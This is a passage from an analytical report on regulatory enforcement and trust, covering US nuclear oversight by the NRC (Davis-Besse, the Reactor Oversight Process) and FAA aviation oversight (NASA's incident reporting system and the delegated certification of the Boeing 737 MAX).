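The nursing-home data gave little support to deterrence. Braithwaite and Makkai, in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, found some evidence that homes complied better when their directors thought inspectors would detect violations. The directors' expectations about the likelihood and severity of punishment made no difference. Makkai and Braithwaite (1994), in *The Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence*, followed the homes over time and again found partial support for the effect of detection.

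The sanctions may still have been useful. All the homes faced much the same penalties, so the researchers could compare only directors who feared them more with directors who feared them less. They could not observe a home that knew the government was powerless. They therefore could not test the pyramid's claim that persuasion works because it is backed by the threat of sanctions.

Deterrence did much better in American workplaces. In 2009 OSHA began to issue press releases about facilities that broke safety rules. It used a cutoff to decide which cases to publicise, so Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, could treat publicity as nearly random for cases close to the cutoff. His causal evidence is therefore stronger than the evidence from the nursing homes. After a press release, other facilities substantially improved their compliance and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed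 210 additional inspections to achieve the same improvement.

Johnson studied how this kind of public naming affected facilities that learned of someone else's disgrace, whereas the Australian researchers found that stigma did harm in the nursing homes that inspectors had judged. A regulator might therefore frighten an industry into compliance while making the firm it punishes more resentful. According to the American Economic Association's summary of Johnson's research, facilities improved only in areas where unions were strong. Publicity apparently worked because workers could act on it, which gives some support to tripartism's idea of empowering a third party.

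Firms can also exploit a cooperative regulator. Scholz reports that many of the OSHA inspectors Bardach and Kagan interviewed had been fooled at least once by a firm that earned their confidence through years of good behaviour and then took advantage of casual inspections. He also cites Chester Bowles, who worked for the American price-control office during the Second World War. Bowles guessed that about 20 per cent of firms will obey any rule, 5 per cent will always try to break it, and the other 75 per cent will comply as long as they believe the government will punish the 5 per cent. If he was roughly right, a regulator that stopped punishing firms because most are honest would eventually lose most firms' cooperation.

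## US nuclear regulation: accused of hostility in 1994 and of capture in 1996

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial nuclear power plants in the United States and keeps resident inspectors at every operating plant. Congress created it in the 1970s to take over safety regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had also been promoting nuclear power. Unlike most of the Australian nursing home directors, many nuclear executives in the 1990s did not think their inspectors were fair. In October 1994 their trade association gave the NRC a report that described the agency as inconsistent, badly managed and a threat to the industry's future. Less than two years later, a watchdog group accused the NRC of letting the industry regulate itself.

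### What the executives believed

The association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, had hired the consulting firm Towers Perrin to survey senior executives at all 44 companies that operated reactors. The NRC's *Briefing by Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) on Their Nuclear Regulatory Review Study* (1994) is the transcript of a public meeting on 21 December 1994 at which Leonard Wass, who led the study, explained his method. The companies returned 81% of the questionnaires, and the consultants also interviewed top nuclear managers at each one. They slanted many questions for or against the NRC because they thought neutral wording drew bland answers. Respondents could still resist the slant, as when 80% disagreed that the NRC sometimes got involved in their recruitment. Still, the method was better at finding grievances than at testing them. The consultants looked through their notes for examples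 only after they had settled on their conclusions.

The executives thought well of the NRC's formal rules and its staff's technical competence, but complained about how the agency oversaw plants in practice. Phillip Bayne, the association's president and a former plant manager, said a plant could satisfy one inspector for five years and then have to spend a lot of money because the next one disagreed. Companies could appeal but rarely did, and executives said their people feared retribution. In one example from the report, someone at the NRC told a manager to do as he was asked or get a lower score in the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP), the agency's periodic rating of each plant.

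Ivan Selin, the NRC's chairman, said that threat was outrageous if it had happened. He objected more to the wording of the complaints than to their substance. Towers Perrin had stated its main findings as facts, for instance that the NRC "has been unable to address its own management problems". Selin asked whether the consultants had verified this or the executives merely believed it. After several exchanges, Wass accepted that readers should take each finding as the industry's view. The association's chairman, Linn Draper, agreed, saying "they didn't study you, they studied us". Selin, who had begun by disagreeing with six of the seven findings, then said he would agree with them if they "were written in less inflammatory language".

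The rewording changed what each side had to defend. The original claim was that the NRC could not manage itself, which the commissioners had to either refute or admit, and which the consultants could not support without evidence about the NRC that they had never collected. The reworded claim was that most executives believed this, which a survey could support and the commissioners could accept without admitting fault. Selin could then ask what the executives wanted him to do differently, which took up much of the rest of the meeting.

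If the NRC had treated every accusation as a perception, it would not have found out whether an inspector really made a threat. It dealt with incidents separately. Its staff were already going through more than 600 specific issues from the report and had picked out about 100 that might require correction.

Much of the evidence at the meeting was consistent with both sides' accounts. Selin joked that the report disproved its own claim of pervasive intimidation, because frightened companies would not have produced it. Bayne replied that licensees sounded like "happy campers" when the NRC asked them for comments, but gave different answers once they were anonymous. Selin had also checked whether the number of violations changed when a plant got a new senior inspector. It changed by more than 15% at only about five of 44 sites, which suggested that inspectors were fairly consistent. Draper pointed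 out that companies might just do whatever the new inspector wanted.

Bayne and Selin disagreed in the same way about the ratings. Bayne noted that average SALP scores had hardly moved since 1986 and 1987, although the NRC's own performance indicators showed marked improvement. An executive could easily conclude that inspectors kept raising their standards. Selin denied it, said that the last improvements were always the hardest to make, and asked the industry to take his word for it.

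Commissioner Kenneth Rogers was troubled that the report left out seven years of changes he considered profound. This omission fits Jervis's point that cooperative acts attract less attention than threatening ones. Rogers suggested that companies that feared retribution should disagree in public, where everyone could see any retaliation. Draper doubted this would work, because the public would assume the NRC was arguing for safety and the company for money.

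Selin did not think every plant had earned a cooperative regulator. He said some managements would work on a problem with the NRC, while others needed hitting over the head to get their attention. He asked how inspectors should tell them apart, and Bayne had no answer.

### The opposite charge

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, spent two years investigating the NRC and in 1996 accused it of serving the industry. The title of its report, *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, comes from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that his agency had given in to industry pressure. POGO counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that at least 62 plants had not made, and 389 that operators claimed to have made but the NRC had not verified. Since 1984 the agency had closed 33 of 62 high-priority safety issues without requiring any change. POGO also cited a 1993 report by the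 NRC's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, in which inspectors said they lost rewards and promotions if they found violations.

These figures are better evidence of slowness than of capture. The NRC might close an issue without new requirements because it had given in to the industry, or because it had studied the problem and found it smaller than feared. By Carpenter and Moss's definition, POGO also needed to show that the industry had caused the leniency. POGO's best evidence was that NRC managers had accepted all of the industry's 25,000 comments on new technical specifications over their own staff's objections.

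POGO also quoted Selin complaining that when the NRC raised a problem with motor-operated valves, the industry had denied it without investigating, and the agency had to spend much time and money proving that it existed. He does not sound like a captured regulator, but POGO took his complaint as a sign of how much the NRC depended on companies for basic information. The episode also helps explain why an inspector might start to expect evasion.

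The two accusations are more compatible than they seem, because an agency can be overbearing about small things while being too patient about large ones. The executives mostly complained about individual inspectors' demands at individual plants, while POGO complained about serious problems that affected many reactors at once.

The case of George Galatis, an engineer at the company that owned the Millstone plant in Connecticut, illustrated POGO's charge. Galatis reported that the plant routinely moved all the hot fuel from one of its three reactors into a storage pool during refuelling, which the reactor's safety documents did not allow. *Time* magazine put the story on its cover in March 1996, and the Inspector General found that NRC staff had known about the practice for years. All three reactors shut down, and the NRC would not let any of them restart without a vote of the commissioners.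 Millstone workers had also complained of retaliation for raising safety concerns. The NRC had set up a team in July 1993 to reassess how it protected such workers, so it knew about the general problem well before the scandal.

Afterwards, probably in response to Millstone, the agency checked more strictly whether plants matched their design documents, and it recorded more low-level violations. In Senate testimony in July 1998 (*United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission Programs and Nuclear Safety Regulatory Issues*), the NRC attributed the increase to its own push for consistency and compliance, not to any decline in safety, and conceded that it might have set the threshold for a violation too low. The rising count of minor violations looked like hostility to a company whose safety record was improving.

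### A threat from the Senate

In June 1998 the Senate Appropriations Committee was about to consider a proposal to cut over 700 of the NRC's 2,934 staff, including more than 500 who worked on the oversight of power plants. Shirley Ann Jackson, who had succeeded Selin, warned in *Statement by the Chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Jackson, 1998) that the NRC would lose nearly 40% of the people responsible for reactor safety and could no longer do its job. She recognised several of the draft report's criticisms as long-standing industry complaints. The draft compared the NRC's staffing with that of French and Japanese regulators. Jackson answered that France had one national utility with three standard reactor designs, while the United States had more than 40 utilities and about 80 designs.

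Congress then cut far less. By the end of July, the Senate had voted the agency $470.8 million and the House $467.5 million, about 4% less than the $488.6 million it had requested. But in the NRC's *High-Level Waste Testimony* (1999), the agency told senators that their July hearing had "played an important role in accelerating changes already underway". It planned to cut 175 staff over two years, and it had closed the office that analysed operating experience from all the plants and passed on the lessons.

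The NRC had begun to look for more objective ways to rate plants in 1996, two years before the threat. It also faced critics outside the industry. In July 1998 it noted that the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, wanted it to be stricter. The industry and these critics could both support clearer standards, though they hoped for opposite results.

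### How the Reactor Oversight Process works

In April 2000 the NRC replaced its old ratings with the Reactor Oversight Process, which sorts evidence about each plant into four colours. Some evidence comes from performance indicators that the companies report themselves. A reactor with more than three unplanned shutdowns in 7,000 hours of operation, for example, goes from green to white. The rest comes from inspections. The NRC colours an inspector's finding about reactor equipment by estimating how much the problem increased the yearly chance of core damage. An increase below one in a million is green, up to one in 100,000 is white, up to one in 10,000 is yellow, and anything above that is red.

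Suppose that a backup pump is broken for three months, and that without it the chance of core damage is higher by 6 in 100,000 per year. The increase for that year is

$$\frac{6}{100{,}000}\times\frac{3}{12}=\frac{1.5}{100{,}000}$$

which makes the finding yellow. If the company had repaired the pump within two weeks, the increase would have been about 2.3 in a million, and the finding white.

A published table, the Action Matrix, then determines the response. Its "cornerstones" are seven areas of performance, such as emergency preparedness and the condition of safety systems. The original version, simplified, was as follows.

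| Results for the plant | What the NRC does |
|---|---|
| All green | Routine inspections only |
| One or two whites in different cornerstones | Extra inspection of the cause |
| Two whites in one cornerstone, or one yellow | Broader inspection and a meeting with senior officials |
| Several yellows, one red, or repeated problems | Team inspection of the whole plant and possible orders |
| Unacceptable performance overall | The plant may not operate |

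The table resembles an enforcement pyramid, and it addressed the main complaints of 1994. Managers could trace an extra inspection to a particular finding and dispute its colour rating, and inspectors who disliked a company could no longer threaten it with a poor overall score.

In return, the NRC gave up the overall assessments of plants that Selin had told the executives in 1994 it would not stop making. He had said that before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, inspectors had seen all the pieces of the problem, but because the pieces were different, nobody had raised the alarm. Under the new process, a series of small oddities could each be rated green.

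### The hole at Davis-Besse

On 7 March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a pineapple-sized cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked nozzles, and the acid had eaten through six inches of carbon steel. Only a stainless-steel lining three-sixteenths of an inch thick held in the pressurised water, and it had bulged and begun to crack. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), this was the American industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island.

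There had been signs for years. The plant's unexplained leakage rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25. Staff had to clean boric acid off the air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, which they had seldom needed to do before. The acid clogged radiation monitors hundreds of times, and rust turned up in their filters. A company official said that in 2000 he had shown a resident inspector photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the lid itself. The inspector did not remember the photographs and said he would not have thought them significant anyway.

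Until the discovery, every rating Davis-Besse received under the Reactor Oversight Process was green. The new rules limited inspection reports to issues of more than minor significance, so inspectors stopped reporting the plant's leakage, which was below the legal limit of one gallon a minute. FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, later estimated that the leak that caused the cavity had been about 0.025 gallons a minute. In 2000 the NRC had also dropped its inspections of plants' corrosion programmes, which it had rarely carried out. GAO suspected that closing the operating-experience office had made it harder to learn from leaks elsewhere.

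But the reform cannot explain all of this. The corrosion had gone on for at least four years, and the NRC had considered FirstEnergy a good performer under the old system too. The NRC's regional office was short of staff and was focused on plants with worse records. Inspectors had noticed the boric acid but did not know it could corrode steel. The Reactor Oversight Process probably removed some chances to catch a problem that the agency was already missing.

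#### Why the plant kept running

In August 2001, after inspections at a South Carolina plant found large cracks around its nozzles, the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. Inspecting the nozzles required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its Davis-Besse plant's next refuelling at the end of March. The NRC had good reason to suspect a leak there, because all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked, leaking nozzles. A FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too.

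NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down. At the end of November, FirstEnergy offered to shut it down by 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler until then, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if necessary. The NRC accepted and dropped the order. In its 28 years, the NRC had ordered an operating power plant to shut down only once, in 1987, when it caught control-room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

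Critics thought the agency had lost its nerve. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision: NRC Has a Brain, But No Spine* contrasts the compromise with the staff's earlier judgement that the plant might be hazardous. In December 2002 the Inspector General, Hubert Bell, concluded that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on the company. He also found that the NRC seemed to want absolute proof of danger before closing a plant.

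Richard Meserve, by then the NRC's chairman, answered for all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003). He accepted one of Bell's five findings in part and called the rest "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He argued that the request to the plants had always allowed them to justify a later date, and that the draft order was a precaution in case FirstEnergy failed to do so. The staff had agreed unanimously that a few more weeks posed no significant safety concern. The cracks turned out to be within the range the staff had predicted, and nobody at the NRC had known about the cavity. Meserve conceded that the staff should have documented their reasons earlier.

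He was right that Bell could not fairly judge the decision by a hole that nobody at the agency knew about. But GAO also faulted the decision based on what the NRC did know. In September 2001 the staff had concluded that the plant failed four of five safety principles, and the record does not show how the plant later came to meet them. GAO's consultants thought the NRC's estimate of the risk was too low, and even that estimate exceeded what the agency normally accepted.

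The staff's unanimity may also mean less than Meserve thought. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017) cites surveys in which 13% of the agency's workers said in 2015 that fear of reprisal would keep them from disclosing a suspected violation of law. Those surveys came more than a decade after Davis-Besse, so they can only suggest that some people kept quiet in 2001.

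The NRC reacted very differently to Bell's second inquiry, which examined how the agency had overseen the plant during the refuelling of 2000. In *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S*, Collins (2004) agreed for the staff that the agency should improve its programmes. Bell (2004) noted in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* that the reply also acknowledged an "institutional failure". In the first inquiry, Bell had accused the staff of putting a company's money ahead of safety, while the second was about what they had overlooked. Admitting to having missed something is much easier than admitting to a bad motive, and this may explain the change of tone better than the strength of the evidence does.

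The NRC had negotiated in good faith with FirstEnergy while the company was deceiving it. In January 2006, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the agency in the autumn of 2001 about the condition of the reactor.

### The industry's own inspectors

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities set up in 1979 after Three Mile Island, also missed the problems at Davis-Besse. INPO sends teams to each plant about every two years. The teams include managers and engineers from other companies' plants, and they rate what they find. INPO does not publish the results, but it gives them to the company's chief executive and compares plants at closed meetings of the industry's leaders.

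*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, explains why executives accepted blunt criticism from INPO that they would have fought if it had come from the government. After Three Mile Island, each company knew that an accident at a badly run plant could close well-run ones too, so they all had an interest in finding each other's weaknesses. The reviewers also ran reactors, which would be reviewed in turn. A poor rating embarrassed a chief executive in front of his peers and could raise the company's insurance premiums, but it did not lead to fines or press coverage.

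INPO relies on secrecy to keep its reviews candid. The Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the consumer group Public Citizen, sued to obtain INPO reports that the NRC held, and a federal appeals court ruled against it in 1992. One of the project's attorneys later wrote the foreword to POGO's report on capture. Outsiders cannot tell honest peer review from mutual protection, and tripartism would require companies to let someone like that attorney take part in oversight.

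INPO has also needed the NRC's backing. It had criticised Peach Bottom for years with little effect. INPO's pressure on the owner's board helped to force out top executives only after the NRC closed the plant in 1987. As in Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, persuasion worked better once a severe sanction was plainly available.

### The NRC under Executive Order 14300

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, in which he accused the NRC of guarding against remote risks without regard to the harm of having less nuclear power. The order gave the agency at most 18 months to decide on applications for new reactors and required it to rewrite its regulations. The next month Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson.

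The proposals that followed are large. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes one that is 553 pages long. The first major reactor rule to become final under the order, in October 2026, is fairly modest. It lets companies support their applications with data from reactors that the Departments of Energy and War have tested, but companies must still show that their own designs meet the NRC's requirements (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026).

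Oversight of existing plants is changing too. In September, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter to the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, that counts 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision and says the agency has already "rebaselined" the Reactor Oversight Process. The letter supports efficient regulation but asks whether anyone has assessed how the changes together will affect safety and independent oversight. It also requests every formal objection that NRC staff have filed. In 1998 the same committee was considering whether to cut a quarter of the NRC's staff.

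The order puts the NRC's independence in more doubt than the 1998 budget threat did, because the agency is carrying out the order, whereas Congress backed away from most of the proposed cut. The order does not prove capture, since a president who wants more reactors can weaken a regulator without the industry's help.

### Spiral, capture or both?

Most of the acts in dispute were ambiguous. An inspector who asked for more than the rules required might have been bullying the company or responding to a real danger, and a company that never appealed might have been content or afraid. The alleged threat over a SALP score would be an exception if it happened.

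Before 1994, neither side checked its suspicions well. Executives told their trade association about their fears more readily than they told the NRC, and Towers Perrin collected their opinions without testing them. The December meeting was a late check, but it worked fairly well. The 1998 draft report was a poorer check, because the Senate committee was ready to consider deep cuts based on staffing comparisons that the NRC had not had a chance to answer.

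The years from 1996 to 1998 come closest to a hostile attribution spiral. After Millstone, the NRC enforced its rules more strictly. The companies took the growing number of trivial violations it cited as proof of the hostility they had complained about, and their complaints reached senators who could cut the agency's budget. But the NRC had good reason to be stricter, because it had been too lax at Millstone. It also broke the pattern by conceding the criticisms it thought were fair.

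The NRC's ratings were subjective and it penalised some trivial faults, but later evidence did not show that it meant to harm the industry. The suspicion that FirstEnergy was being dishonest in 2001 was correct, though the NRC had enough evidence at the time to insist on an inspection even if the company was honest.

The reforms that began in 1998 probably ended a spiral. They gave companies a way to contest particular findings and removed much of the individual discretion that executives had feared. They also made the NRC more dependent on what companies told it, and the industry had pressed for much of this. Whether that amounts to capture depends on whether the industry sought the changes that made the problem at Davis-Besse harder to catch, such as the closure of the operating-experience office. The NRC told the Senate that it had closed the office to save about ten posts.

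## US aviation: protected incident reports and delegated certification

Since 1976, American aviation has had an office outside the regulator that shares lessons among operators. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) polices pilots and certifies aircraft, but it pays the space agency NASA to collect reports of mistakes and near misses, and has agreed not to find out who sent them. Pilots still use the system heavily after 50 years. The FAA also trusts aircraft manufacturers to do some of its certification work, letting some of their employees decide on its behalf whether a design meets its rules. Delegation to Boeing contributed to the approval of the 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice in five months.

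### Why the reports go to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way into Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

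The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975 and soon decided that NASA should receive the reports instead. A pilot who strays off course learns something useful, but the FAA can suspend the pilot's licence for the error. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA recognised its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. NASA knew about aviation and could not punish anybody. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

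### From a wrong chart to an alert

In 2023 NASA learned that the official charts for pilots and for controllers gave different directions for the holding pattern at a radio beacon called Gipper. A holding pattern is the loop that aircraft fly while they wait, so a pilot could have turned one way while the controller expected the other.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how NASA handles such a report. The report arrives on paper or online with an identification strip bearing the sender's name and contact details. Within five working days, two analysts read it to look for crimes, accidents and urgent hazards, and they may phone the sender if something is unclear. NASA then removes everything that could identify the sender or anyone else involved and returns the strip as a receipt. It keeps no copy of the strip and eventually destroys the original report, so it could not name the sender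 later even if the FAA asked.

NASA reported the holding pattern in a "For Your Information" notice, the less urgent of its two kinds of written alert. NASA had no power to order a response, but the FAA's charting office confirmed the discrepancy, said it was telling the Chicago control centre, and expected to correct the charts by 5 October.

### What protection a reporter gets

NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026) includes a report from a private pilot who was flying up the California coast. He tried at least four times to reach controllers by radio, got no answer, and descended to stay beneath the controlled airspace around Monterey. He then lost track of his position and flew half a mile into that airspace for about a minute.

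The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) defines two protections for him. First, the FAA may not ask NASA for his report or use it to punish him. Second, if the FAA learns of the incursion in another way, such as from radar, it can still find that he broke the rules, but it will not fine him or suspend his licence if he meets four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found him in violation of its rules in the previous five years. And he must prove that he sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when he should have noticed it, so he needs the strip back as proof.

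Small changes to the pilot's story would change the result.

| What the pilot did | Does the FAA get the report with his name? | Could the FAA fine or suspend him? |
|---|---|---|
| Strayed in by mistake and reported within 10 days | No | No |
| Strayed in by mistake and reported after a month | No | Yes, if it learns of the incursion elsewhere |
| Flew in on purpose | No | Yes, if it learns of the incursion elsewhere |
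| Had an accident there | Yes | Yes |
| Was smuggling drugs | Yes, and so does the Justice Department | Yes |

The finding stays on his record, so he can in effect use the waiver only once every five years. The FAA says it grants the waiver because filing a report indicates "a constructive attitude". It has thus committed in advance to taking a charitable view of an ambiguous act, but it does not extend that view to acts that are unambiguous or do too much harm.

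### What the reports can and cannot show

NASA received 11,992 reports in June 2026, up from about 400 a month in the program's early days, and issued 35 alerts. Since 1976 it has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. People evidently trust the system, and the FAA says that NASA has never breached its confidentiality. But pilots also have a selfish reason to file, since a report is free and can protect them from a suspension.

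It is much harder to establish that the reports make flying safer. NASA says they contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical phases of flight, and to the training that teaches crews to work together. It also concedes that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". Pilots nationwide gained access to the system at the same time, so researchers cannot compare them with a group that lacked it.

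Trends in the number of reports don't settle the matter either. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic sharply reduced flying. At the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which runs a similar programme for business aviation, monthly reports fell from 210 to 146 in the first half of 2025. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) offers several explanations, including the end of winter weather, safer flying and less willingness to report. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026) concluded that the foundation's data could show where risk was concentrated but not how much it had changed.

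NASA does not check whether reports are true, and an accurate report may change nothing. One controller described a jet and a small plane on a collision course near Teterboro Airport in New Jersey, begged for somebody to change the approach, and wrote that controllers had been "screaming about this for years".

### How Boeing's employees came to act for the FAA

The FAA must certify every American aircraft design before airlines can use it. Federal law lets it delegate much of this work, and it has done so for more than 50 years, as have regulators in other countries. The manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, and the FAA could not hire enough people to repeat all their work.

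Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers to act for it. Many were company employees, and they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization, under which it approves a company and the company chooses and manages the people who act for the FAA. Boeing paid and managed about 1,500 of these representatives, who mostly communicated with the FAA through other Boeing staff, whose role was partly to reduce the number of questions that reached FAA specialists. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that engineers used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

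The FAA meant to delegate routine, low-risk items and keep anything new or critical to safety for itself. For the 737 MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91 tasks.

### What the FAA did not learn about the 737 MAX

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they were mounted in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. It relied on one sensor at a time. The sensor in use failed on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. On both flights, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down and the pilots could not recover. The two crashes killed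 346 people.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of how the aircraft gained approval. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, with access to about 600,000 pages of records.

In June 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, if they emphasised it as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They decided to call it MCAS internally but describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. An authorized representative agreed. Boeing's lawyer later told the committee that the employees had simply decided to keep the name MCAS, but he did not mention the different description for outsiders.

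Training mattered to Boeing because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator sessions for pilots moving to the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 and had an option on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by itself, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew about it. The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and Boeing said that no rule required it to do so.

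In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act more strongly at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The committee could not determine whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

Boeing also discovered in August 2017 that a standard warning, meant to tell pilots when the aircraft's two sensors disagree, did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. It planned to delay the fix until 2020, and an authorized representative consented. Boeing kept delivering the aircraft without telling its customers or the FAA about the problem.

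### Pressure on the people who were supposed to check

The committee obtained a November 2016 Boeing survey of the company's authorized representatives. Of those who answered, 39% perceived "undue pressure", and 29% feared consequences if they reported it. The two senior managers of the MAX programme knew of the survey but told investigators they did not consider undue pressure a significant problem.

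Some representatives did raise the right concerns inside Boeing. In 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016, another asked what would happen if it activated repeatedly. Colleagues reassured them, and the FAA did not hear about either exchange.

FAA specialists judged that Boeing's approach to a rudder cable on the MAX and to lightning protection on the 787 was potentially unsafe and broke FAA rules, but their managers overruled them. In a survey that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the FAA's certification service thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Across the wider safety organisation, 49% of respondents thought that nobody would act on safety concerns, although 69% felt comfortable reporting them. Only a quarter of the 7,147 staff replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to answer.

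The committee called all this regulatory capture. Its evidence is better than POGO's against the nuclear regulator because it links particular decisions to Boeing's requests. But managers sometimes have good reasons to overrule specialists, and the survey measured only what employees believed about their leaders' motives.

### Tighter rules, then a gradual return of powers

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that can move the flight controls without the pilot's input. The FAA must approve each manufacturer's employee who will act on its behalf, and can penalise company managers who interfere with those employees' work. Before it delegates findings on a critical new feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about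 how pilots will react. Each of these provisions addresses a specific failure in the MAX case.

The act also required new airliners to have a modern system for ranking cockpit warnings, which the 737 lacks. Boeing had earlier persuaded the FAA that adding one to the MAX would be impractical and too expensive. Congress later exempted the last MAX models on condition that the fleet receive other safety features. The FAA certified the largest of them, the MAX 10, in October 2026. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reported that this triggered the requirements for those features.

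The powers the FAA recently returned to Boeing concern a different step, airworthiness certification. A type certificate approves a design, whereas an airworthiness certificate confirms that one finished aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly. According to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026), the FAA withdrew Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternating weeks. In July 2026 the FAA let Boeing certify every MAX and 787 again, on the grounds that the two sets of inspectors had been reaching similar findings.

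The test was sensible because lenient Boeing inspectors should have found fewer faults in their weeks than the FAA found in its own. But Boeing's inspectors knew the FAA was comparing their results with its own, and two teams that look in the same places can miss the same defects.

In January 2024, a panel that filled an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in mid-air, though nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. At the time, only FAA inspectors could do the final check and issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX, but missing bolts behind a cabin wall are easy to overlook at that stage. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford argued in 2026 that returning the final checks to Boeing would free his inspectors to look for defects earlier in production.

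After the blowout, the FAA limited Boeing to building 38 MAX aircraft a month. By the summer of 2026, the agency had raised the limit to 47, moving back down the enforcement pyramid one step at a time, as Ayres and Braithwaite recommended.

### Sharing information and handing over judgement

Both arrangements rest on trust, but the FAA gives up different things in each. When a pilot reports a mistake to NASA, the FAA gives up the pilot's name and some chances to punish. It still decides whether, for example, a chart is wrong and what to do about it. When the FAA delegates a certification task, it hands over the decision and may see only the conclusion. A Boeing engineer could fully comply with the rules and still not tell the FAA about a test that would have changed its mind.

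A pilot can write to NASA without asking an employer, but an authorized representative who worried about MCAS raised the concern with colleagues whose schedule depended on the answer. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA commissioned after the crashes, recommended that these engineers be able to communicate directly with the FAA without fear of punishment.

NASA is a third party, but its role is nearly the opposite of the one tripartism gives third parties. It cannot sue or take part in negotiations, and it protects people from the regulator when they report incidents. This helps it get people to report but leaves it with little power to make anyone act, as the controller at Teterboro found. A similar reporting system for AI incidents would face the same trade-off.

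### Too much trust, or too few people?

Another reading of the MAX case is that the FAA delegated so much because it was short of staff, and that a better-funded agency could have used the same system safely. The House Committee found a good deal of evidence for this. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 employees for 1,500 authorized representatives. Only 24 of the employees were engineers, and only six of those were senior. Two technical staff covered each Boeing aircraft programme, and some were new to the work. The international panel doubted that this was enough. If FAA engineers had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have noticed that it could overpower the pilot's other controls.

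More engineers could not have fixed everything, however. FAA specialists objected to the rudder cable and the lightning protection, but FAA managers overruled them. FAA test pilots knew about the MCAS redesign but did not tell the colleagues who approved the manual. Boeing had no duty to tell the FAA about the 10-second test, so extra staff would have learned about it only if they had thought to ask.

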